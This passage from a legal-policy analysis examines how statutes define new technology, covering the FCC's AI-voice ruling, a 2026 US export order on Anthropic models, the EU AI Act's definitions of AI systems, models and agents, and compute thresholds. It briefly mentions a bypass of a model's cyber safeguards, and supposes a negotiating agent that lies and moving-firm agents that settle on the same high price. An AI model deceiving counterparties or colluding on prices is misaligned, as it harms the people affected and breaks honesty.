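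The European Commission responded in July 2023, five years after the Court's ruling, by proposing a separate regulation for plants made with new genomic techniques. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, leaving formal adoption for 2026. Under the deal, plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most of the GMO rules, while other gene-edited plants would face a lighter version of those rules. The new rules apply only two years after they enter into force, so in 2026 the directive still governs these plants as the Court read it in 2018. The regulation does not cover gene-edited animals or microbes.

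### An "artificial" voice and the end of deference

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state primary. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act prohibits many calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

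The FCC's reading barely stretches the word "artificial". Speech synthesisers existed in 1991, and the natural contrast is between a live person talking and a machine producing speech. A harder case would be a call-centre worker who speaks live through software that changes their accent, because a person is talking but a machine generates the sound the customer hears.

The same Act also restricts automatic diallers, but defines them more narrowly, as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply this definition to systems that dial from a stored list, even though such systems annoy people just as much. Marketers had largely stopped using random dialling by then, so the restriction missed most of the calls that Americans complained about.

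Until 2024 the FCC's view of "artificial" would have been hard to overturn in court. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the statute's best reading themselves. They may consider an agency's view, especially one it adopted early and has held consistently. They must also respect any power Congress has given the agency, such as the power to define a term, but they no longer treat ambiguity alone as giving an agency such power.

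A year later, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* further limited the authority of agency interpretations. The case concerned unsolicited faxes, which the 1991 Act also restricts. The Act defines a fax machine as equipment that converts a paper document into a signal sent over a regular telephone line, or prints such a signal on paper. Many businesses now receive faxes as email attachments, and in 2019 the FCC ruled that online fax services fall outside the definition. Lower courts had treated such orders as binding because another statute requires challenges to FCC orders to be filed in the courts of appeals within a short deadline. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a trial judge in a private lawsuit must decide independently whether the agency read the Act correctly.

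The effects reached other parts of the Act within weeks. The FCC had treated text messages as calls since 2003. In July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under one of the Act's provisions, while a judge in Oregon held that the same provision does cover text messages. The FCC's ruling on AI voices will probably survive this kind of review because its reading is the natural one. But companies and people suing over AI calls can no longer rely on that ruling alone.

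In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a statute's words keep the meaning they had when Congress passed it, though they may apply to new things as the world changes. "Money" in a 1937 tax law always means a medium of exchange, but which things serve as one depends on the facts of the day. *Loper Bright* repeats that a statute's meaning is "fixed at the time of enactment". In principle, then, American judges reject evolutionary interpretation but accept new applications of an old meaning. An AI voice fits easily within a fixed meaning of "artificial", but remote access to an AI model is much harder to fit within "export".

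### Is using a model an "export"?

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

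Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. By Anthropic's account, the method uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass gave users a working cyberweapon.

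Lutnick cited two provisions as legal authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, such as China and Russia. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, without public consultation. Citing section 744.22 is odd because the provision concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national.

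Both provisions control items that cross a border or that someone hands to a foreigner. The order therefore depended on their old wording covering a service in which a customer types a question and receives an answer while the model stays on Anthropic's computers.

The regulations control "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The definition says this information can take forms such as blueprints, diagrams, formulae and "models". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that "models" has been on the list since at least 1996, well before anyone used the word for products like Claude. Beside blueprints, it means a physical or mathematical representation of a product. Reading it to cover Claude would substitute another sense that merely shares the same spelling, which no theory of changing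 meaning supports. There is a better argument that the definition covers a model's weights, since anyone would need them to run a copy, but customers never receive them.

The letter also covered "release" of the models to foreigners inside the United States. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the obstacles to treating access to a model as an export. In 2016 the department explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown adds that the department treated remote use of software as not being an export in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and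 2014, which were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

The department's best argument on "release" may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. If that transfers the model's abilities, access does reveal something. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison fits the regulations but is weaker on the facts, because distillation can be far faster than reconstructing a large program by hand.

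Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein also suggested that an answer containing working attack code might be "technology", because it is information someone needs to use a controlled item, and the user clearly receives it. This reading fits the wording much better, but it would support a control only on dangerous answers, not on every use of the model. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

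An English court applying Wilberforce's test might be more receptive to the government. The purpose of export control is to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile armies, and a foreign service that can use a model remotely has little need to own it. But the department's settled reading, on which cloud companies had built their businesses, weighs against the government. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power. The bill is only modest evidence of this, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt and the Senate had not acted.

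No court resolved these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Three days later Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, citing the company's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew all the controls. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

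Bloomberg published Lutnick's first letter, but the technical evidence behind it is not public. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for that evidence in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that section 4817 requires, and whether other companies' models had the same capability.

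Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" and provides for a voluntary arrangement instead (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). The administration reportedly finished the details in August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the result "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, also calls it a de facto licensing system. Conner writes that nobody outside can tell which models it covers, who may see it or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. After June a developer had reason to cooperate whatever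 the legal merits, because the department had shown that it could take a product off the market in an evening.

In November 2026 the department wrote a new rule to address a related problem, Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to ship the chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a set amount to companies based in China or certain other countries. The licence covers the shipment of a physical chip, which is clearly an export, so the rule does not depend on treating the rental of computer time as one. The rule took effect immediately but allowed 60 days for public comment. It also formally removed the tariff-like category for model weights, based on training compute, that was created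 by a January 2025 rule the administration had declined to enforce.

### Fair notice and strict construction

The oldest limit on stretching a statute applies to criminal laws. In 1926 William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a court convicted him under a 1919 Act against moving stolen motor vehicles between states. The Act covered cars, lorries, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1931. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law should give fair warning in language ordinary people understand, and that "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests something that moves on land. Congress knew about aeroplanes in 1919 but had not mentioned them.

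Two principles apply in that case. Fair notice means that people must be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. Strict construction, which American lawyers call the rule of lenity, means that a court resolves real doubt about a penal law in favour of the accused.

Neither principle entirely stops courts from extending older statutes to new technology. The 1990 Act on embryos carried criminal penalties, yet the House of Lords read it broadly. A scientist who had made a cloned embryo in December 2001, relying on Crane's judgment, would have learned later that this had been a crime. Nobody seems to have done so, which may be why the problem attracted little attention. The judges were also deciding a civil question, whether a regulator could issue licences, and it is easier to read a definition broadly when nobody is being prosecuted.

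Notice matters for agencies as well. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against two television networks because the agency had tightened its indecency policy only after the broadcasts. An "is informed" letter gives more notice than a fine for past conduct, since Lutnick told Anthropic what he required before threatening to punish anything. Other developers learned only that two named models needed a licence, and had no criteria for judging whether their own would be next.

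EU law is less protective in one respect, because the Court of Justice's interpretation of a directive normally applies from the date the directive took effect. Sweden's agriculture board advised researchers in 2015 that some gene-edited plants were not GMOs, and on the Court's reading that advice was already wrong when the board gave it. A prosecutor still cannot rely on a directive alone to convict someone. The AI Act lacks that safeguard because it is a regulation and applies directly, and companies that misjudge whether its definitions cover them risk large fines.

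### Authority, and a comparison with trade tribunals

It matters who extends a definition as well as how far its words go. A court can extend a statute only as far as its language and purpose allow, and an agency only as far as the legislature has authorised it. *Loper Bright* should make the limit on agencies stricter in the United States, but export control is partly exempt from that effect. The 2018 Act excludes most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies generally use to challenge agencies and the one on which *Loper Bright* relied. Legion would have had to show that the department had gone beyond its statute altogether or had violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it misread a word.

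WTO panels have no agency to defer to. Trade tribunals also worry less about notice, because a government that loses a WTO case normally has to change its measure but owes nothing for the past. The nearest thing to strict construction in trade law is *in dubio mitius*, the maxim that an unclear obligation should be read in the way that burdens the state less. The Appellate Body did not decide in the music case whether the maxim applies in WTO disputes. A broad reading of China's commitment therefore had less serious consequences for China than a broad reading of the statute would have had for McBoyle.

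Domestic and EU courts give a law's purpose more weight than WTO panels do. Bingham relied on purpose to set aside words in a definition, and the Court of Justice used it to add a condition to an exemption. The panel on information technology products, by contrast, refused to let the aim of free trade in technology decide what the tariff schedules covered. This difference is justified because a court can often identify the aims of the one legislature that wrote a statute, while a trade commitment is a bargain between governments that wanted different things from it.

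Legislatures can also correct a bad reading, but their speed varies widely. The British Parliament took nineteen days after Crane's judgment. Congress added aircraft to the stolen-vehicle law in 1945, fourteen years after McBoyle went free. EU negotiators took more than seven years to agree on gene-edited plants, and China has never renegotiated its entry on sound recordings.

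## Defining AI in words: the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique from a list. The list, set out in an annex, covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation methods. The software also had to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives, but much ordinary software does that, so the scope depended largely on the list. The EU had similarly defined genetically modified organisms by how they are made. As its one safeguard, the AI draft let the Commission update the list by delegated act.

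Even so, the list was both too broad and too narrow. Statistics and search are so common that a fairly plain spreadsheet might have qualified as AI, while a technique invented later would have been missing until the Commission added it. Ojanen records that AI companies and the Council, which represents the member governments, wanted a narrower definition based on machine learning, for legal certainty. The Parliament wanted a uniform definition that would also cover future systems.

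The final 2024 text has no list. Lawmakers took most of its wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose definition many governments have borrowed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), by Sun, Parker and colleagues, traces that wording to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes an agent that perceives its environment and acts on it. The OECD in turn revised its own definition during the EU negotiations to try to keep the two aligned.

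The remaining difference is that the OECD notes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness, while the EU put both ideas in the definition itself. At least for autonomy, this turned an observation into a condition that a product has to meet to count as AI.

### Seven elements, one of which does the work

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) of the Act into seven elements.

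- An AI system is "machine-based". Quantum computers count, and so would a biological system that computes.
- It operates with "varying levels of autonomy". This excludes only tools that people control entirely by hand. A program is autonomous enough if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, even if a person typed the input.
- It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning while in use. The word "may" makes this optional.
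- It has "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer can write the goal into the system, or the goal can emerge from the training data.
- It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
- Its outputs are things "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so other kinds of output can qualify.
- The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Changing the data in another program is enough.

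A payroll program from the 1980s arguably meets every condition on this list except the fifth. It runs on a machine, calculates each salary without help, has an objective, decides how much to pay and changes people's bank balances. It falls outside the Act only because it does not infer. The Commission calls inference a "key, indispensable condition", and *AI know it when AI see it*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, similarly describes it as arguably the most important element of the definition.

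The word "infer" has several meanings. In logic, to infer is to draw a conclusion from premises. AI engineers use "inference" for running a finished model, as opposed to training it. Recital 12, which explains the definition, covers both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. The European Commission gives more weight to the ability to derive models or algorithms, because under the article a system infers *how* to generate outputs. Developers of a spam filter, for example, collect emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the training program derives a rule from the features that separate them, whereas people wrote all the rules in the payroll program.

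This explains the word "how" but fits the rest of the phrase poorly. Article 3 defines input data, separately from training data, as the data a system uses to produce an output. A spam filter's input is the email that has just arrived, but the filter learned to recognise spam earlier, from other data. A court would therefore have to read "input" in Article 3(1) more loosely than "input data" in the same article. It probably would, since otherwise the AI Act would exclude most machine learning products, which stop learning before they go on sale.

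Expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have written down, are harder to classify. They can, for example, suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. Recital 12 counts knowledge-based approaches as AI, but it excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically. In an early medical expert system, doctors supplied all the rules, and an engine combined them to reach a conclusion that nobody had written for that patient. But a payroll program combines rules too. The Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, and later in the same document mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

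### What the Commission leaves out

The first version of the guidelines appeared in February 2025, a few days after the definition and the Act's list of prohibited practices began to apply. Companies had reason to want them. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out that breaking a prohibition can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and that Recital 12 does not settle all the questions Article 3(1) leaves open. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They exclude four kinds of system from the definition.

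| Excluded system | Example | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | A model that approximates cloud physics to speed up a weather simulation | It can infer, but does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
| Basic data processing | A database search, a chart of sales by region | It follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by formula | It applies preset rules and does not learn from data |
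| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can match its performance |

The exclusion of basic data processing follows from Recital 12. The other exclusions need more argument, and the first of these contradicts the recital. According to the paraphrase in Kellerhals Carrard's *Keyword Index*, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". If so, anything that infers goes beyond basic data processing. The European Commission holds that some systems infer without going beyond it. That position requires a minimum amount of inference, which neither the article nor the recital mentions.

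The chess example has a similar problem, because a chess program of this kind is mostly search, and elsewhere the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that make something AI. That passage reproduces much of the annex of techniques that lawmakers deleted from the 2021 draft, so the list is back in use as guidance. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche call the guidelines less technologically neutral than the Act, but add that the Commission can revise them regularly.

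The Commission also suggests that long use of a system in a "consolidated manner" can indicate that it does no more than basic data processing. In the gene-editing case, long use was at least evidence of safety, which the directive was meant to protect. But age is a poor indicator of simplicity. Image recognition with deep neural networks became common in the 2010s. By the late 2030s it will have been in consolidated use for more than twenty years, and it still won't be simple. Taken literally, the indicator would exempt a technique from the Act after it had spread widely enough to affect most people.

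Suppose a bakery chain uses a simple statistical optimiser that fits a straight line to two years of sales. It finds that one shop sells 200 loaves on an ordinary day, three fewer for every degree above 20°C and 60 more on a Saturday. Each night it orders the number of loaves likely to leave the least waste. The software worked out the figures 200, 3 and 60 from data, so on the plain words of Article 3(1) it inferred how to generate its output and is an AI system. However, the guidelines mention linear regression, the method it uses, in their passage on optimisation. That sentence is ambiguous and may exclude either regression itself or only systems that speed it up. Whether the software counts as AI hardly matters for the bakery, since the Act puts no duties on most AI systems and bread orders are not on its list of high-risk uses.

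Credit scoring is on that list, and banks have long used logistic regression, a close relative of the bakery's method, to estimate whether an applicant will repay. If the exclusion covers the bank's score, the bank avoids the high-risk rules while a competitor that makes the same decisions with a neural network has to follow them. A narrower reading is better. The Commission justifies the exclusion on the grounds that these systems improve computational performance and do not adjust "decision making models in an intelligent way". A credit score is used to decide something about a person rather than to speed up a calculation, so the exclusion should not apply. Courts are unlikely to have to choose between these readings soon, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline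 that its research service keeps up to date.

### "Infers" compared with a generic treaty term

"Infers" would pass the test from the San Juan River case, since it names an activity and the Act has no end date. But an interpreter of the Act hardly needs to presume what lawmakers intended, because they wrote in Recital 12 that the definition should provide "the flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field". The signatories of the 1858 treaty left no comparable statement about "comercio". A laboratory whose system learns by a method unknown in 2024 therefore cannot plausibly argue that lawmakers meant only the methods of their day.

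The recital also includes an instruction to distinguish AI systems from "simpler traditional software", which no treaty term in the earlier cases had. "Comercio" came to cover tour boats while still covering cargo boats, but under the Commission's approach, "AI system" can expand to new techniques while older ones drop out as they become routine. Someone must keep deciding what has become routine, so the category is less predictable than a generic term that only grows.

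The Commission's guidelines also carry less weight than treaty parties' later practice does under the Vienna rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act, but the Parliament and the Council adopted it, so the Commission's view alone does not amount to an agreement among the lawmakers. The Court of Justice may well rely on Recital 12, as it relied on a recital in the gene-editing case, and still reject the Commission's additions to it.

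### ChatGPT and a law organised by purpose

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. It clearly fell within the definition of an AI system, and even the 2021 list covered it as machine learning, but the rules that depended on the definition were a problem.

The draft sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It banned some uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring, required transparency for others and added no requirements for the rest. A program sold for sorting job applications is therefore high-risk. ChatGPT can write poems and rank job applicants, and OpenAI released it without a particular purpose that could place it in a category.

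Meyers and colleagues identify a second failed assumption in the draft, that an AI system is a product one firm develops and sells. But OpenAI could also supply the model behind ChatGPT to other companies, which built their own products on it, as Microsoft did with Copilot. The paper, written for the think tank CERRE, had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others.

Lawmakers could arguably have kept the original design. An AI model does nothing until someone puts it into a system, so the provider of each system could have remained responsible for it, and a system with several uses could have had several classifications. But firms building on models were already arguing that they could not answer for something they had not made, and model developers replied that they could not answer for uses they had not chosen. Lawmakers also came to believe that some risks arise from the model itself,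 however it is used. According to Ojanen, France, Germany and Italy initially objected to regulating models because they thought the Act should regulate applications, not the underlying technology.

In the end lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the provider markets the model, so a company cannot escape it by advertising a general model for a single use. Models used only for research or prototyping before release are exempt. The article does not quantify "significant" or "a wide range", but the Commission later supplied numerical criteria based on training compute.

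ChatGPT, the product people use, is a general-purpose AI system under Article 3, meaning that it is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Meyers and colleagues found few provisions in the Act that mention such systems, and these mainly cover supervision and cooperation with providers of high-risk systems.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

The Act thus sets separate duties for companies that provide models and companies that provide systems, but it never defines "AI model". Article 3(63) uses the term but explains only which models are general-purpose. Recital 97 adds that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission's guidelines on AI systems do not cover the difference between models and systems.

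It is hard to find an accepted meaning to fill the gap. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 other documents, mostly regulations and standards, and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, against 43 for models. They also found that the OECD had changed what it meant by "model". In 2019 a model was a representation of the system's environment, as a weather model represents the atmosphere. By 2024 it was chiefly the core component that turns inputs into outputs, although the same OECD document also describes it in other ways. The newer meaning fits language models much better, because it is unclear what, if anything, a trained language model represents. Unlike "sound recording", "model" took on a new sense.

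For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters and its architecture, the specification of how to calculate with them. Under this definition, a component of a chat service belongs to the model if it is made of trained parameters. The model therefore includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a finished model. It does not include the system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation), a database that the service searches for answers, or the "temperature" setting, which controls how much the wording varies. Safety filters are part of the model if they have trained parameters, which is a little unsatisfying because a trained filter that can work on its own looks more like a second model than like part of the first.

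The test is easy to apply, but the same weights can behave very differently in different products. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model, and argued that the ability to write sexual content came with that model. The court looked at what they had added, including system prompts and the way they had configured the safety constraints. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, the developers had changed only the system, not the model, which also makes them responsible.

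Model developers may also bundle weights, filters and a system prompt and call the whole package a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic later made the same change. Sun and colleagues recommend that a company whose product clearly contains a model should have a model provider's duties, whatever else the product includes. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could avoid the model rules by adding a chat window.

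### A chat model with tools

A company might connect a chat model to a web browser, a calendar and an email account, and sell it as an assistant that books travel and answers messages. This product is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. Agents clearly meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" describes an agent better than it describes a spam filter, and an agent influences its environment when it sends emails and makes bookings.

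Adding tools to a general-purpose model does not change its weights, so it remains the same model. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools are part of the system. The answer can matter because anyone who supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and help to give, unless the tools are open-source. An email company may not know that it is a supplier when an agent uses its software.

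It is harder to say which rules apply to the agent. An agent that usually books trains does high-risk work when its owner tells it to shortlist candidates for a job. Meyers and colleagues see two possible outcomes, neither good. The agent's legal category could change from task to task, or its provider could follow the high-risk rules all the time, even for harmless tasks. A provider can partly protect itself by ruling out hiring in its instructions. A customer who changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one can then legally become its provider. It is fair to hold whoever chooses the use responsible for it, but a small employer can't test or document a system that someone else built.

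Some of the duties are also a poor fit. High-risk systems must be suitably accurate, which assumes that each task has a right answer to measure against. Negotiating a price has no right answer, and an agent doing it for its owner might get a better deal by lying.

### A group of agents

In a larger case, one agent divides the job of moving an office among five others, which hire movers, order furniture and cancel the old lease. If one company built and connected them all, the group is probably a single AI system with a single provider. This fits the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, under which a system may contain several models and the configuration that links them.

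Now suppose the agents belong to different companies, and the customer's agent bargains online with the agents of three moving firms. Nobody configured them as a group, and each is a separate system that takes the others' messages as input. Every provider could comply with the Act and the exchange between the agents could still cause harm, for instance if the movers' agents settled on the same high price. Article 3(1) refers to "a machine-based system" but gives no rule for counting systems.

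The Act does cover some interaction between AI systems. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and providers of high-risk systems must analyse such interaction after a product goes on sale. But these duties fall on each provider separately, and arranging an office move is not a high-risk use.

Both cases resemble the New Mexico bill that defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots but kept a disclosure duty suited to credit scores. The AI Act's definition covers agents as written, but its duties mostly suit products that one firm makes for one purpose.

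Meyers and colleagues trace the mismatch to the supply chain lawmakers had in mind, which runs from a model developer to a system provider to the "deployer" who uses the product. Real products combine models from several companies, and online platforms have become important intermediaries. Microsoft's catalogue alone hosts more than 1,700 models. Article 3 defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, so a platform that offers only models does not clearly fit any of the Act's roles. The three argue for "value-chain neutrality", meaning the law should not favour one way of dividing work among firms. Under their proposal, one company would still be responsible before a product goes on sale, but afterwards every firm involved would have to share information about problems. Amazon and Microsoft both run model platforms, though the proposal would give platforms more to do.

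More broadly, they argue convincingly that a definition can become outdated even if it names no technology, because it assumes who does what. The EU's 2002 definition of an electronic communications service described conveying signals, which suited telephone companies. It left many internet calling services outside rules that their competitors had to follow, until a later law removed the distinction.

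### Did breadth make the Act last?

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks that no wording could have solved this problem. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he argues that nobody can predict how AI will develop from its earlier stages. His example is AI agents, which he says even flexible definitions could not have anticipated. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, an article for The Regulatory Review, adds that a definition that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027. Schrepel also objects that the Commission can update the Act's annexes but not Article 3, which contains the definition. The 2021 list of techniques was in an annex, so when lawmakers deleted the list, they gave up the easier way of changing the definition.

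Ojanen draws a more favourable conclusion from the same history. In Ojanen's view, the broad definition and the chapter on general-purpose models both helped the Act to last by widening its scope, although the chapter departs from technology neutrality by singling out one kind of AI. Ojanen therefore thinks a law's durability depends on whether its scope can expand as technology changes, and that neutral wording is only one way to achieve this.

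Schrepel criticizes the definition itself too harshly. At the end of 2026 it still covers the main AI products on the market, including agents, and the disputes are mostly about old and simple software. But this is weak evidence for functional wording, because the list of techniques in the 2021 draft would also have covered these products, as machine learning. The two definitions will lead to different results only if someone builds powerful AI with a technique outside the list.

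Schrepel has the stronger case on the rules that depend on the definition. Lawmakers could add a chapter on models because the Act was still a draft. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the Commission's proposal and about twenty months before the EU published the final text. If OpenAI had launched it in 2025, adding the chapter would have required a new regulation, and until then the Act would have had no rules for the models behind the most widely used AI products. Ojanen is right that the addition improved the law, but it doesn't show that the finished text can adapt. Agents became common products only after publication, and the Act has no chapter for them.

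## Defining AI by training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set a training-compute threshold for the AI Act's phrase "significant generality". They treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission thought a precise list of tasks was not feasible, and it wanted conditions that the many companies affected could check easily.

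### Why lawmakers count compute

Developers know how much compute they use because they have to buy or rent the chips, and they know early because they book the hardware before starting a large training run. The AI Act relies on this when it expects developers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training ends. A rule that depended on tests could apply only to a working model, after the developer had spent the money and perhaps made something dangerous.

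Compute also roughly tracks ability. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a scaling law in which loss is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>, where *C* is training compute. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 10 per cent, and multiplying it by ten cuts the loss by about 29 per cent. The curve has no step where a model becomes risky, so lawmakers had to choose a threshold, and they have mostly chosen powers of ten.

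*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives two reasons why more capable models worry regulators. Many abilities, such as automated hacking, are useful to criminals as well as to everyone else. People also use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm.

### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
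| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Sign that a model is general-purpose, with duties on documentation, copyright and a public summary of training data | Not binding, but the Commission enforces the Act on this basis |
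| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Transparency and incident reports; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with further criteria, set by decree | Duty to assess and reduce risks over the system's lifetime | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Reports to the government, including safety test results | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
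| US export rule of January 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Licence needed to export the weights of closed models | Never enforced; formally removed in November 2026 |

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue in the notification that the model is an exception. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards to rebut the presumption, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,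 whichever is higher.

The 10<sup>23</sup> threshold is less strict. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train it, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can qualify. The Commission chose the figure after looking at eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, or weights. One argument for counting compute instead of parameters is that the model with the most parameters had used the least compute, because its developer trained it on much less text.

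### Working out the number

One way to estimate compute is to multiply the chips' theoretical maximum by the average share of peak speed they achieved. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, a share of 50 per cent reduces the estimate from 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The other method starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

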